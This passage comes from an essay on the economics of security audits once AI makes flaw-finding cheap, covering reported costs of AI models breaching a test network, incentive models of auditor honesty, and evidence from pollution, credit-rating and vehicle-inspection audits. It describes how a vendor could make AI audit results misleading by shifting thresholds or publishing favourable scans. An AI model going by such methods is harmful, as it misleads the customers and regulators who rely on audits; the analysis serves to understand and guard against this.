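Computing costs are far below any of these prices. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. The older GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

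The $168 covers only the use of the model during one run, so comparing it with Synack's average of $18,300 does not show that a penetration test now costs 99 percent less. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. It switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A commercial tester has to agree the scope with the client, avoid damaging live systems, write a report and return to check the repairs.

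The model also had an easier job than an auditor, because it needed to find only one way in. A client wants to know about the other ways in too, and how confident to be in the system's security if the tester finds none. In the $600,000 example, computing costs like AISI's would come out of the $21,000 left for search, so even a large further saving there would hardly change the fee.

Searching for flaws is still rapidly getting cheaper. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes tests on a critical flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In the first attempt, the best model ran for 25 hours at a cost of $350 and didn't find it. In July 2026 a model found it for $43, and by September one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Xint sells flaw-finding software, and it knew in advance that there was a flaw to find. An auditor doesn't know whether there is one, and also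 has to pay for searches that find nothing. Even so, a 90 percent fall in two months makes the 95 percent cut in the example look plausible.

### What stays scarce

Helix, a technology vendor, tells buyers that a penetration-test quote is "mostly an estimate of expert time". If AI makes searching for flaws nearly free, clients will mostly pay for the work AI can't yet do cheaply. That currently includes sorting the findings, as Anthropic's backlog of unreviewed flaws shows. Models are getting better at confirming their own findings, so this bottleneck may ease, but someone still has to decide which flaws matter to the business and which repairs can wait.

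Access also costs money. Helix warns that the headline price may not cover listing the client's systems, creating accounts and preparing test data. An auditor may also need a restricted cyber model, on whatever terms its vendor sets. Part of the fee that once paid engineers then goes to the AI vendor. If an outside auditor uses a vendor's model to audit that same vendor, the company being audited receives part of the audit fee.

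Testers still rely on people for judgement. In *AI Penetration Testing*, Doyle (2026) advises buyers to choose between AI and human testers according to the application's risk, its business logic and their compliance needs. In *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves*, Pogorelec (2026) describes research by the industry body CREST, which found that 81 percent of firms that imitate real attackers' methods now use AI beyond experiments but give it limited autonomy. CREST has an interest in its members' future, but the finding describes what firms already do, which makes it more persuasive than a prediction.

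Some of the scarcity comes from contracts. Penetrify advises buyers to budget separately for a person if their contract requires a certified human tester, even though it would gain from telling them otherwise. As long as contracts include that requirement, part of the fee will remain, however good the models become.

Clients may also want someone to sue if an audit misses a flaw. A company that runs a scanner itself generally has no outside auditor to hold responsible. A firm that signs an opinion risks its reputation, and sometimes its money, and it will charge for that risk even if an AI did all the reading.

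A trusted name also helps a firm keep its margin. Sherlock says a leading firm's certificate carries weight with investors and exchanges, and has economic value apart from the depth of the review. Research on financial audits gives some support for paying extra for a name. Moon, Shipman and colleagues (2018), in *Do Clients Get What They Pay For?*, separated the premium an auditor charges across its clients from anything extra it charges on a particular engagement. They found that the premium across clients was associated with better audits, but found no evidence that the extra charge on a particular engagement was.

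AI could therefore split the market. Well-known firms might keep much of their margin, while lesser-known firms compete on price with anyone who can run the same model. The lesser-known firms' margins could become very thin, which may also give them less reason to report bad news.

### Does cheaper search raise total spending?

When audits get cheaper, total spending rises only if buyers purchase enough extra audits to outweigh the lower price. In the Trail of Bits example, the fee falls from $600,000 to $201,000, so clients would have to buy about three times as many audits to spend as much as before.

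There is certainly unmet demand for cheaper audits. The Arbitrum scheme had received 367 applications by the time auditors completed those 18 audits, and the proposal on Goverland calls audits "prohibitively expensive" for early-stage projects. But the applicants were asking for a subsidy, so the number of applications doesn't show how many projects would pay $20,000 of their own money for an audit.

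Existing customers could also buy more. Synack, which sells continuous testing, says most organisations test only about 32 percent of their attack surface (the parts of their systems an attacker could reach) in each engagement. If the average test costs $18,300, testing everything at the same rate would cost about $57,000. A two-thirds price cut would reduce that to about $19,000, slightly more than the customer pays now. But many companies may have left parts untested because they hold little of value.

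Smart-contract projects have tended to add new kinds of review to the old ones. Most established projects now combine an audit by a firm, a contest in which hundreds of researchers search the same code, and a standing reward for anyone who finds a flaw later. Sherlock, which runs such contests, puts the annual security budget of projects with substantial funds at $150,000 to $500,000. If projects add AI scans to these reviews, they will spend more on security in total.

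Cheap search also creates new demand by helping attackers. Many more criminals can afford to find a flaw for $4 than for $17,000, so a company has to look for its own flaws more often. The Information's *‘Nobody’s Ready’* reports that flaws found by AI have set off a corporate spending spree on security. The chief executive of Atomicwork, a software company, told roughly 30 engineers to drop everything and prioritise security.

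This is good evidence that total security spending is rising, but weaker evidence about spending on audits. Atomicwork's engineers were doing security work inside their own company, so their time doesn't appear in any auditor's revenue. We also can't attribute all of the increase to lower audit prices, because frightened companies would probably have spent more even if prices had stayed the same.

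Companies will most likely spend more on security overall and much less per search. Spending on outside auditors could rise or fall, depending largely on whether customers, insurers and regulators still ask for a signed opinion when the company can show them a clean scan that cost $100.

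## Why would an auditor tell the truth if the audit earns almost nothing?

An auditor who cares only about money will report bad news if getting caught hiding it would cost more than hiding it earns. Most of that cost is lost future profit, so an auditor who makes almost nothing on audits has little financial reason to be honest. An AI vendor's incentives are harder to judge, because a vendor that gives audits away can still lose customers for its other products, but may also gain far more from a clean result than an ordinary auditor would.

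The usual definition of audit quality comes from DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*. It is the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will both discover a problem in the client's system and report it:

Audit quality = (chance of finding a flaw) × (chance of reporting it once found)

Suppose a human team finds 60 percent of serious flaws and reports 95 percent of those it finds. The quality of its audit, meaning the share of all serious flaws it reports, is 57 percent. An audit by an AI that finds 95 percent of the flaws has the same quality if the AI's owner passes on only 60 percent of the findings. Models have quickly become better at finding flaws, as their CyberGym scores show. The share of findings that gets reported depends on incentives, and a better model doesn't automatically raise it.

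### What stops an auditor from pleasing a client

An auditor's tie to a client comes from a quasi-rent, the expected profit above running cost that the auditor would lose if the client left. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) summarises DeAngelo's account of how the quasi-rent arises. A new auditor has to learn the client's systems, so the first audit costs more than later ones. Auditors know the later audits will be profitable, so they compete for the client by charging less than cost for the first.

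Say the first audit costs the auditor $50,000 and each later one $30,000. The auditor might bid $35,000, lose $15,000 in the first year and then charge $36,000, earning $6,000 a year. If the client leaves after one year, the auditor never gets the $15,000 back. The client can therefore press for a more favorable report by threatening to leave.

But the auditor has other clients. If it has 200 of them, each worth $6,000 a year, and all would leave on learning that it had lied for one, lying puts $1.2 million a year at risk to protect $6,000. DeAngelo expected large audit firms to be more independent than small ones because the quasi-rents from all their clients act as a "collateral bond". Arruñada's *Audit Quality* (2000) likewise treats fee income spread across many clients as the key private safeguard.

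Simunic and Stein doubted this because nobody had demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing, and they found the link between the size of the bond and the chance of discovering a flaw very vague. AI scanners may fit the theory better than accounting firms did, because a scanner's threat model and its record of dismissed findings improve with use. The cost of switching also helps independence in one respect, since it makes it harder for the customer to threaten to leave over an unwelcome finding.

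Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, tested whether auditors at America's five largest accounting firms were more afraid of losing a client or losing their reputation. Measured by clients' sales, no client made up as much as 0.2 percent of a whole firm's business, but the average client made up about 8 percent of its local office's, which gave the office a reason to please it. Yet among 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow, the offices were more likely to warn that a company might fail if it was one of their larger clients. Reynolds and Francis concluded that the auditors were protecting their reputations.

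Francis, who held a professorship named after KPMG, sent the paper to the US Securities and Exchange Commission to dispute part of the case for banning auditors from consulting for their audit clients. Two years later Arthur Andersen, one of the five firms, collapsed after wrongly certifying Enron's accounts. The result may still be right about the average client, but an average over thousands of audits can look sound even if auditors give in to a few very valuable clients.

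### Why honesty needs a profit margin

An auditor's other clients serve as a collateral bond only if they are profitable. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out how profitable sales must be to deter cheating when buyers can't check quality before paying. They assumed that sellers place no value on honesty, that no court enforces promises, and that every buyer hears at once about anyone who cheats. Under these assumptions, a seller whose price only covers its costs will still cheat, because it loses nothing when buyers stay away. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for more than the minimum quality they can check.

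The remedy is to pay the auditor more than a careful audit costs. Suppose a careful audit costs $10,000, a careless one that looks the same costs $1,000, the auditor does one audit a year, and the interest rate is 5 percent. At a price of $10,000, the auditor gains $9,000 by being careless and has no future profit to lose. At $10,450, an honest auditor earns $450 a year indefinitely, which is worth $9,000 today, so cheating no longer pays if buyers always catch it and stop hiring the auditor. If they caught only one careless audit in ten, the premium would have to be $4,500.

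Klein and Leffler compared this premium to "protection money" that buyers pay for good behaviour. The idea goes back at least to Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths earned high wages partly because customers had to trust them with precious metals.

The premium attracts new firms, but they can't win customers by charging less, because buyers would take the low price as a sign of low quality. They compete instead by spending on things that would lose their value if the firm cheated, such as a brand, and that potential loss gives them a reason to stay honest. This stops working if both sides know which sale will be the last, because the seller then has no future sales to lose by cheating. A start-up that sells cheap audits and plans to close within a year is close to that position.

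AI makes it less tempting for an auditor to save money by doing careless work. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) describes a German laboratory that carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for BSE, or mad cow disease, mainly to cut costs. The government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle. If AI brought the cost of a careful audit down from $10,000 to $1,500, a careless auditor would save only $500, and a premium of $25 would be enough if buyers always caught the cheat. Lower audit costs therefore protect buyers fairly well against a lazy laboratory, but not against an auditor like Andersen, which allegedly got lucrative other work from Enron in return for the pass.

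Strausz calls this second kind of cheating capture, and his model shows how much profit it takes to prevent it. In each period a new seller arrives with a product whose quality is anywhere from 0 to 1. Buyers will pay exactly what the product is worth if they know its quality. A certifier can establish the quality at a cost of *c* and charges a price of *p*. The better products get certificates, and the rest sell for *p*, which turns out to be their average quality. The seller of a worthless product would therefore pay a bribe of up to 1 − *p* for a top grade. Buyers abandon the certifier for good after one false grade. It stays honest if:

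*λ*(1 − *p*) ≤ *δ*/(1 − *δ*) × (1 − 2*p*)(*p* − *c*)

The left side is the largest bribe, multiplied by *λ*, the share of its value that reaches the certifier. The right side is the certifier's future profit from honest work. A fraction 1 − 2*p* of sellers buy certificates, each certificate earns *p* − *c*, and *δ*, the discount factor, is what a dollar next period is worth today.

If certification costs nothing and bribes keep their full value, the model gives these results:

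| Price of a certificate | Smallest discount factor that keeps the certifier honest |
|---|---|
| 0 (equal to cost) | None below 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 |
| 0.05 | 0.955 |
| 0.25 (the price a monopolist would choose) | 0.857 |
| 0.293 | 0.854 |

A certifier that charges very little stays honest only if it is extremely patient, and one that charges no more than cost never stays honest. The last row shows Strausz's most surprising result, that raising the price above the monopoly level slightly reduces the certifier's profit but also reduces the largest bribe, so honesty becomes a little easier. This effect is tiny in this example, and charging some margin above cost matters much more.

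He also found that honest certification gets cheaper with volume, because a certifier with more future jobs has more to lose. Price competition therefore tends to leave one large certifier. Pollrich and Wagner suggest in *Informational opacity and honest certification* that a certifier can also guard against bribery by publishing less precise results. This limits the bribes clients can usefully offer, though it may lower the certifier's profit.

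*The Market for Liars* (McLennan and Park, 2003) sets the cost of an audit at zero, which makes its model unusually relevant to automated audits. In the model, reputable auditors charge high fees and refuse bribes for fear of losing those fees. Disreputable auditors accept bribes because refusing them never earns a good reputation. As the reputable group grows, its fee premium eventually shrinks, and beyond a certain size its members start taking bribes too, a problem that AI could make worse.

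Disreputable auditors are very cheap to bribe if it costs little to enter the business. The smallest bribe one will accept is the chance of getting caught, times the discount factor, times the cost of entry. If anyone can start an audit firm on somebody else's AI model for $10,000, the chance of getting caught is 10 percent and the discount factor is 0.9, a $900 bribe is enough. The formula is too pessimistic about newcomers in one way, because it leaves out the reputation they could earn through years of honest work.

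### What lawsuits add

An auditor can also lose money in court. *Auditing Standards, Legal Liability, and Auditor Wealth* (Dye, 1993) treats the audit fee as payment for both information and a claim on the auditor's wealth if the audit proves substandard. Wealthy auditors have more to lose in a lawsuit, so they have more reason to be careful even if each audit earns them little. *Audit Quality and Auditor Size* (1999) compared this explanation with DeAngelo's, using data on lawsuits and on the market shares of auditors who had faced criticism, and found more support for Dye's.

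AI vendors are large companies, which should make them good auditors in Dye's model. But their wealth reassures a buyer only if the buyer can make a claim on it. A bank that relies on its payroll supplier's clean scan probably can't, because it normally has no contract with the AI vendor whose model ran the scan.

### One condition for honesty

The main parts of these theories fit into one condition. An auditor that cares only about money refuses to give a false pass if:

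*g* ≤ *q*(*δM*/(1 − *δ*) + *L*)

- *g* is the gain from the false pass, such as a bribe or a client who stays.
- *q* is the chance of exposure.
- *M* is the yearly profit that the auditor would lose after exposure.
- *δ* is the discount factor, now measured over a year.
- *L* is the liability that the auditor would have to pay.

Losing *M* every year from next year onwards costs *δM* + *δ*²*M* + *δ*³*M* + … = *δM*/(1 − *δ*). With a discount factor *δ* of 0.9, that is nine times *M*. Strausz's condition is the case in which exposure is certain and there is no liability.

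The table shows the largest gain that an auditor would refuse, with *δ* = 0.9 and *L* = 0:

| Yearly profit at stake | 10% chance of exposure | 50% chance | Certain exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $1.8 million | $9 million | $18 million |
| $100,000 | $90,000 | $450,000 | $900,000 |
| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

If competition cuts the profit at stake from $2 million to $100,000, a client can buy a false pass for a little over $90,000, when it used to cost more than $1.8 million. Better detection can't fully make up for this, because even if exposure were certain, the price would rise only to a little over $900,000. Liability could restore the original price, but at a 10 percent chance of exposure it would have to be $17.1 million, far more than a firm with such small profits is likely to have.

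An auditor's incentive to be honest depends on its profit, and a low price can still leave a good profit. A firm that earns $1,000 from each of 2,000 clients has as much to lose as one that earns $100,000 from each of 20. On this view, a large business selling cheap AI audits could be quite trustworthy.

Strausz's argument for volume, however, depends on an assumption that may not hold for AI auditors. In his model, a corrupt certifier risks every future client's fees for one client's bribe, but an AI auditor can give false passes to thousands of clients at once by changing a single threshold. Suppose an auditor with $2 million a year at stake gives 20 false passes, each with an independent 10 percent chance of exposure. The chance that at least one is exposed is 88 percent, so the auditor's expected loss is about $15.8 million. That is $790,000 per false pass, compared with $1.8 million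 if it gave only one. With a thousand false passes, exposure is almost certain, but each needs to earn only a little over $18,000 to be worth the risk.

The condition also applies to small outside firms that audit AI vendors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts on the most advanced AI hold shares in the companies that build it. Suppose the owners of a small audit firm hold $5 million of a vendor's shares, and an honest report would lower the share price by 2 percent. Hiding the bad news would save them $100,000, which is more than the $90,000 bound for a firm with $100,000 a year at stake.

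Such firms also depend on vendors for access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe them risk losing access. This gives the vendor the same kind of leverage over an evaluator that a client has over an accountant, even if the vendor pays no fee.

All these calculations leave out conscience. Many auditors would refuse a bribe that nobody could ever discover, and Strausz observes that documented cases of capture are relatively rare. In *The State of Audit Quality*, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) judge American audit opinions to be extraordinarily accurate, although inspectors had reported deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits they examined.

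High accuracy is weaker evidence of honesty than it sounds. *Are large auditors more accurate than small auditors?* (Lennox, 1999) examined whether British auditors had warned about companies that later went bankrupt. Of 4,511 reports by the largest firms, 42 gave no warning before a failure and 58 warned about companies that survived, so about 97.8 percent were right. But only 1.7 percent of the annual reports in the paper's initial sample came just before a failure, so an auditor who never gave a warning would have been right about 98.3 percent of the time.

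### When the audit is free

A vendor that gives its scans away earns no profit on them. If it had no other business and faced no liability, the condition would fail however small the gain from lying. But customers who catch the vendor lying may also drop its coding agent and its other products, so *M* includes part of that business.

If a vendor earns $1 billion a year from its products and a scandal would cost it 5 percent of this, *M* is $50 million. With a 10 percent chance of exposure, the vendor would refuse any gain of up to $45 million. Few specialist security firms have nearly as much at stake, so a free audit from a large vendor may be more trustworthy than a cheap one from a firm with nothing else to sell.

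Strausz makes a related point about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 American law that separated auditing from consulting. If consulting profits give an auditor more to lose, banning consulting may make dishonesty more tempting. The argument is sound but incomplete, because clients can also use consulting contracts to bribe an auditor, as allegedly happened at Andersen.

The vendor's other business also raises the gain from a false pass. An accounting firm that passes a bad client keeps a fee, but a vendor that passes its own flawed model gets to release it on time. If a serious finding would delay the hypothetical vendor's next release and cost it $80 million, the $45 million bound is too low. Honesty would then be more profitable only if the vendor expected a scandal to cost it about 9 percent of its yearly profit. Findings in customers' code can be expensive too. If a scanner shows that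 the vendor's coding model keeps making the same dangerous mistake, the vendor has a problem with every customer who uses that model.

It is very hard to say how many customers would leave. Andersen couldn't survive as an auditor nobody trusted, but people buy a coding model mainly because it writes good code, so many would probably keep using it after an audit scandal. The evidence from accounting is mixed. McLennan and Park cite one British study in which auditors lost clients after official criticism and another in which criticism didn't reduce demand.

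A vendor might still build a reputation for judging itself honestly. In Strausz's model, a seller who deals with buyers in every period can do this with a discount factor of 0.67. One who sells only in every tenth period needs 0.96, while an outside certifier in the example above needs 0.854. A vendor vouching for its own security is probably closer to the seller who appears in every tenth period. Although AI vendors sell every day, the model assumes that buyers learn the true quality after each purchase, and buyers may not learn about poor security for years.

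AI also makes a flaw that a vendor left out of its report more likely to come to light, because anyone with access to the code can now search it with a rival's model for a few dollars. But finding the flaw wouldn't prove that the vendor had hidden it. The vendor can reply that its scanner missed the flaw, and people may well believe this, since two scans of the same code can give different results. If there is a 50 percent chance that the flaw surfaces and a 20 percent chance that somebody can then show the vendor knew, *q* is only 10 percent.

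### When vendors would report too little or too much

A vendor's incentives depend on whose code it is examining:

| What the vendor's AI examines | What a bad finding does for the vendor | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's own models and systems | May delay a release or alarm customers | Reports too little to outsiders |
| Customer code that the vendor's model wrote | Sells a repair, but may discredit the model | Reports flaws, but plays down a pattern |
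| Customer code that a rival's model wrote | Sells a repair and discredits the rival | Reports too much |
| Customer code that people wrote | Sells a repair, and perhaps a coding agent | Reports too much |

These are predictions from incentives, and a vendor may resist them out of pride, principle or fear of attackers.

A vendor has strong reasons to look for flaws in its own systems, because attackers can exploit any it misses, but much weaker reasons to tell outsiders what it finds. This makes a self-audit more useful to the vendor than to anyone else. The vendor can fix a flaw quietly, which protects its users but keeps the flaw out of the record they use to judge its security. It can also rate a serious flaw as moderate, or accept it as a known risk.

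A vendor can withhold evidence from an outside evaluator so that the evaluator has nothing bad to report. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends letting evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that vendors can't secure a pass by withholding information.

DeAngelo's definition ignores false alarms, so an auditor who condemned everything would count as perfect. Lennox avoids this by separating accuracy from conservatism. A more conservative auditor misses fewer bad companies but wrongly warns about more good ones, while a more accurate auditor can make fewer errors of both kinds. A vendor can make its scanner more conservative but no more accurate by lowering the level of suspicion at which it reports a flaw.

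The vendor may profit from reporting extra findings. At an average of $5 worth of tokens per repair, a million extra findings would bring in $5 million in revenue if customers repaired them all. But if the findings were obviously false, the customers' engineers would soon complain or stop using the scanner. A vendor that wants to keep its customers therefore has good reason to filter out false alarms, as Anthropic's scanner tries to do.

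An exaggerated severity rating is harder to catch than an invented flaw. A customer can rerun an attack to confirm that a flaw is real, but whether to rate it "high" or "medium" is partly a matter of opinion. Comparisons between vendors would be even harder to check. Suppose a vendor announced that code from a rival's model contained twice as many serious flaws as code from its own. Each customer could confirm the findings in its own code, but none could check the total or whether the vendor had searched both sets equally hard.

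Customers will probably notice a vendor that reports far too much before they notice one that reports too little, because their engineers waste time on false alarms but aren't told about flaws the vendor leaves out.

### Can anyone bribe an AI?

A model has an advantage over human auditors because it has no personal finances to protect and no favourite client. Reynolds and Francis note that losing one large client could reduce a partner's pay in a local accounting office, a concern that doesn't apply to a model reading source code. A model also doesn't get bored towards the end of a long review.

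But the model's owner can have all the motives the model lacks. The owner writes the model's instructions, decides how suspicious a piece of code must be before it counts as a finding, and chooses which results to publish. Each of these decisions can make a bad result look good, even if the model's output contains no false statements.

Suppose a scan finds 40 suspected flaws in a vendor's new product and gives each a confidence score. If the owner raises the threshold for reporting a flaw from 70 to 90 percent, the report shrinks from 25 findings to 12. If the owner also tells the model to ignore attacks that require an employee's password, perhaps only five remain. Both choices might be defensible, but it is a problem that the owner can make them after seeing the results.

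An even simpler way to mislead is to choose which scan to publish. Suppose a product has one serious flaw, and each scan has an 80 percent chance of finding it. If the owner runs ten independent scans, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one will miss the flaw. If one does, the owner can publish it and truthfully describe it as the unedited output of an excellent scanner.

A vendor that audits itself doesn't need to bribe anyone. Bribes usually lose some of their value because clients have to disguise them, for example as consulting work, but in a self-audit the whole gain stays within the company. Strausz gives the example of Sony Pictures, which was fined $325,000 in 2002 for inventing favourable reviews of its own films and attributing them to a real newspaper. The offence was claiming that the praise was independent. A vendor that clearly labels a self-audit avoids that deception,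 though readers can't learn from the label how many scans the vendor ran.

Automation may also make hidden findings less likely to come out. To bury a human team's findings, a firm has to keep several engineers quiet, and any of them might talk. In an automated audit, one person may be able to hide findings by changing a threshold.

On the other hand, computers can keep much better records than people do. If a vendor saves the model version, instructions, threshold and output of every scan, an outsider can see which settings changed and when. The outsider can also rerun the audit fifty times to check whether the published result was typical, which nobody can do with an engineer's past judgement. Both checks require the vendor to keep the records and agree to hand them over.

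## What happened in markets where companies paid their own auditors?

When companies chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors usually favoured them, but by very different amounts. Pollution auditors in India falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. When American borrowers began paying Standard & Poor's to rate their bonds, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a category. Studies disagree more about the effects of competition between auditors and of consulting fees.

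### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 its High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution and then reported to the state's pollution board. The board could close a plant or cut off its electricity.

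The scheme's written rules were strict, but Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) write in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the results unreliable. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and fresh certification every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while an honest one cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings.

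The researchers and the pollution board tried a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. Random assignment put 233 under new rules, and the other 240 carried on as before. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
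- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules, which let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

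| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

The auditors' figures for particulates (soot and dust) were especially inaccurate. Under the old rules, they reported that 7 percent of plants were over the limit, but back-checks found that 59 percent were. Real pollution readings vary widely, yet most of the auditors' numbers fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. An auditor who makes up a number in that range saves the cost of measuring and gives the board little reason to investigate.

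The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules. Since the same firms reported more honestly under the new rules, the improvement didn't come from better auditors joining the scheme. Some false reporting continued, as the surplus of readings just below the limit shows.

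The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 percent according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimate. It drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the researchers cap the most extreme readings, though they had good reasons to think those readings were real.

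The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones. Honest reports made plants cleaner only when the plants had reason to fear the consequences. The board threatened closure or cut off power in over 70 percent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

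Extra government inspections did less to reduce pollution. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a separate report on the project, describes raising official inspections at some plants from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution.

### Which part of the package worked?

Nobody knows how much each change contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all of them at once. The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately, and they also doubted that some of the changes could work alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee and no supervision can keep the money or hand some of it back to the client. Back-checks alone leave plants free to hire auditors with a reputation for leniency. Random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the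 measurements.

There are some clues about the effects of individual parts. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonuses began. This suggests the bonuses helped, but the researchers didn't assign them at random, so another change at the same time may have caused the rise. Auditors who had recently faced a back-check also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, where they hadn't expected one.

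The results from Gujarat therefore don't prove that either pooled payment or random assignment works on its own. Governments have still adopted parts of the package. In 2015, Gujarat began using software to assign auditors at random, with plants paying a fixed fee. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also wrote random assignment into India's national audit rules, but left fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that the rules don't mention conflicts of interest over who pays, and that companies will still be able to hire auditors themselves.

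### When borrowers began paying for their ratings

A credit-rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay for these judgements. Moody's started charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. Between those dates, issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P began charging issuers. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Jiang and colleagues (2011), summarizing their work on bonds issued from 1971 to 1978, put the average increase at about 20 percent of a rating category. That lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and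 saved its issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

In those years, S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where it had a greater conflict of interest, meaning those likely to bring in larger fees or those of lower credit quality. If S&P had relaxed its standards for a reason unrelated to these conflicts, ratings for the other bonds would probably have risen as well.

The comparison doesn't show which ratings were more accurate. S&P may have been too harsh when investors paid, in which case charging issuers introduced a bias that offset the earlier one. Testing this requires checking the ratings against what later happened to the borrowers.

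In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch, by comparing industries and years in which it had a larger or smaller share of the market. Where Fitch was stronger, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings. Those ratings were also less closely matched to the interest rates investors demanded, and they predicted default less well. In an earlier draft, *Reputation and competition* (2009), Becker and Milbourn called the ratings "more issuer-friendly and less informative".

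Klein and Leffler's theory predicts this, since an agency that expects less future profit has less to lose by pleasing a client. But Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) allowed for such differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings.

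The evidence from ratings of government debt is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that ratings from S&P and Moody's were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. The evidence that being paid by issuers raised S&P's ratings is fairly strong, but it is still unclear whether competition made ratings worse.

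### Garages that pass dirty cars

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Since garages can't compete on the price of the test, one way they can attract customers is by passing their cars. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010 to see whether garages with more rivals nearby were more lenient.

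Each extra rival within 0.2 miles of a testing station raised a car's chance of passing only slightly, by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after adjusting for factors such as the car's age, model and mileage. The average pass rate was 93 percent, so one more rival meant that about one in every hundred cars that would have failed passed instead.

Leniency is a likely explanation. Rivals had no such effect on garages that tested only their owners' fleets and so had no customers to lose. The effect was also confined to cars built before 2001, whose tests mechanics could manipulate more easily. New garages, which badly needed customers, responded about four times as strongly as established ones. *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, a 2012 study, similarly reports that when a state tightened its emissions standards, over half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately, which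 honest repairs can't explain.

Competition did far more damage in Chile. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, analyzed over 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old. The government decides when a new station may open, so they could follow the same cars and stations before and after a rival arrived. A new rival raised the overall pass rate at existing stations by nearly 10 percentage points. The emissions pass rate rose from 90 to about 95 percent, so the stations rejected about half as many polluting cars. Monitors in those areas recorded about 20 percent more air pollution.

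The rise was largest where a monopoly got its first competitor, and later competitors added little. Barahona and colleagues think this explains the tiny effect in New York, where most drivers already had many garages to choose from. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many stations, they also found almost no effect, even though there is clear evidence of cheating there.

Most of the New York garages also sell repairs, so a garage could have failed a car that should have passed and charged to fix it, much as an AI vendor could exaggerate flaws to sell patches. But drivers could get a second opinion, and those whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to come back the following year. Bennett and colleagues note that service and repairs for one popular model cost over $2,200 a year, so a garage had more to gain from keeping a customer than from selling one repair.

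The evidence from the garages suggests that a vendor's bias depends on what the customer wants. The same vendor may give an exaggerated list of flaws to an engineering team that wants to find them, and a lenient audit to a company that needs a clean result to show its own customers.

### Do consulting fees bias financial auditors?

Accounting firms often sold consulting to the companies they audited. In 2001 American companies started disclosing how much they paid their auditors for each kind of work, and two groups of researchers soon studied the figures and reached different conclusions.

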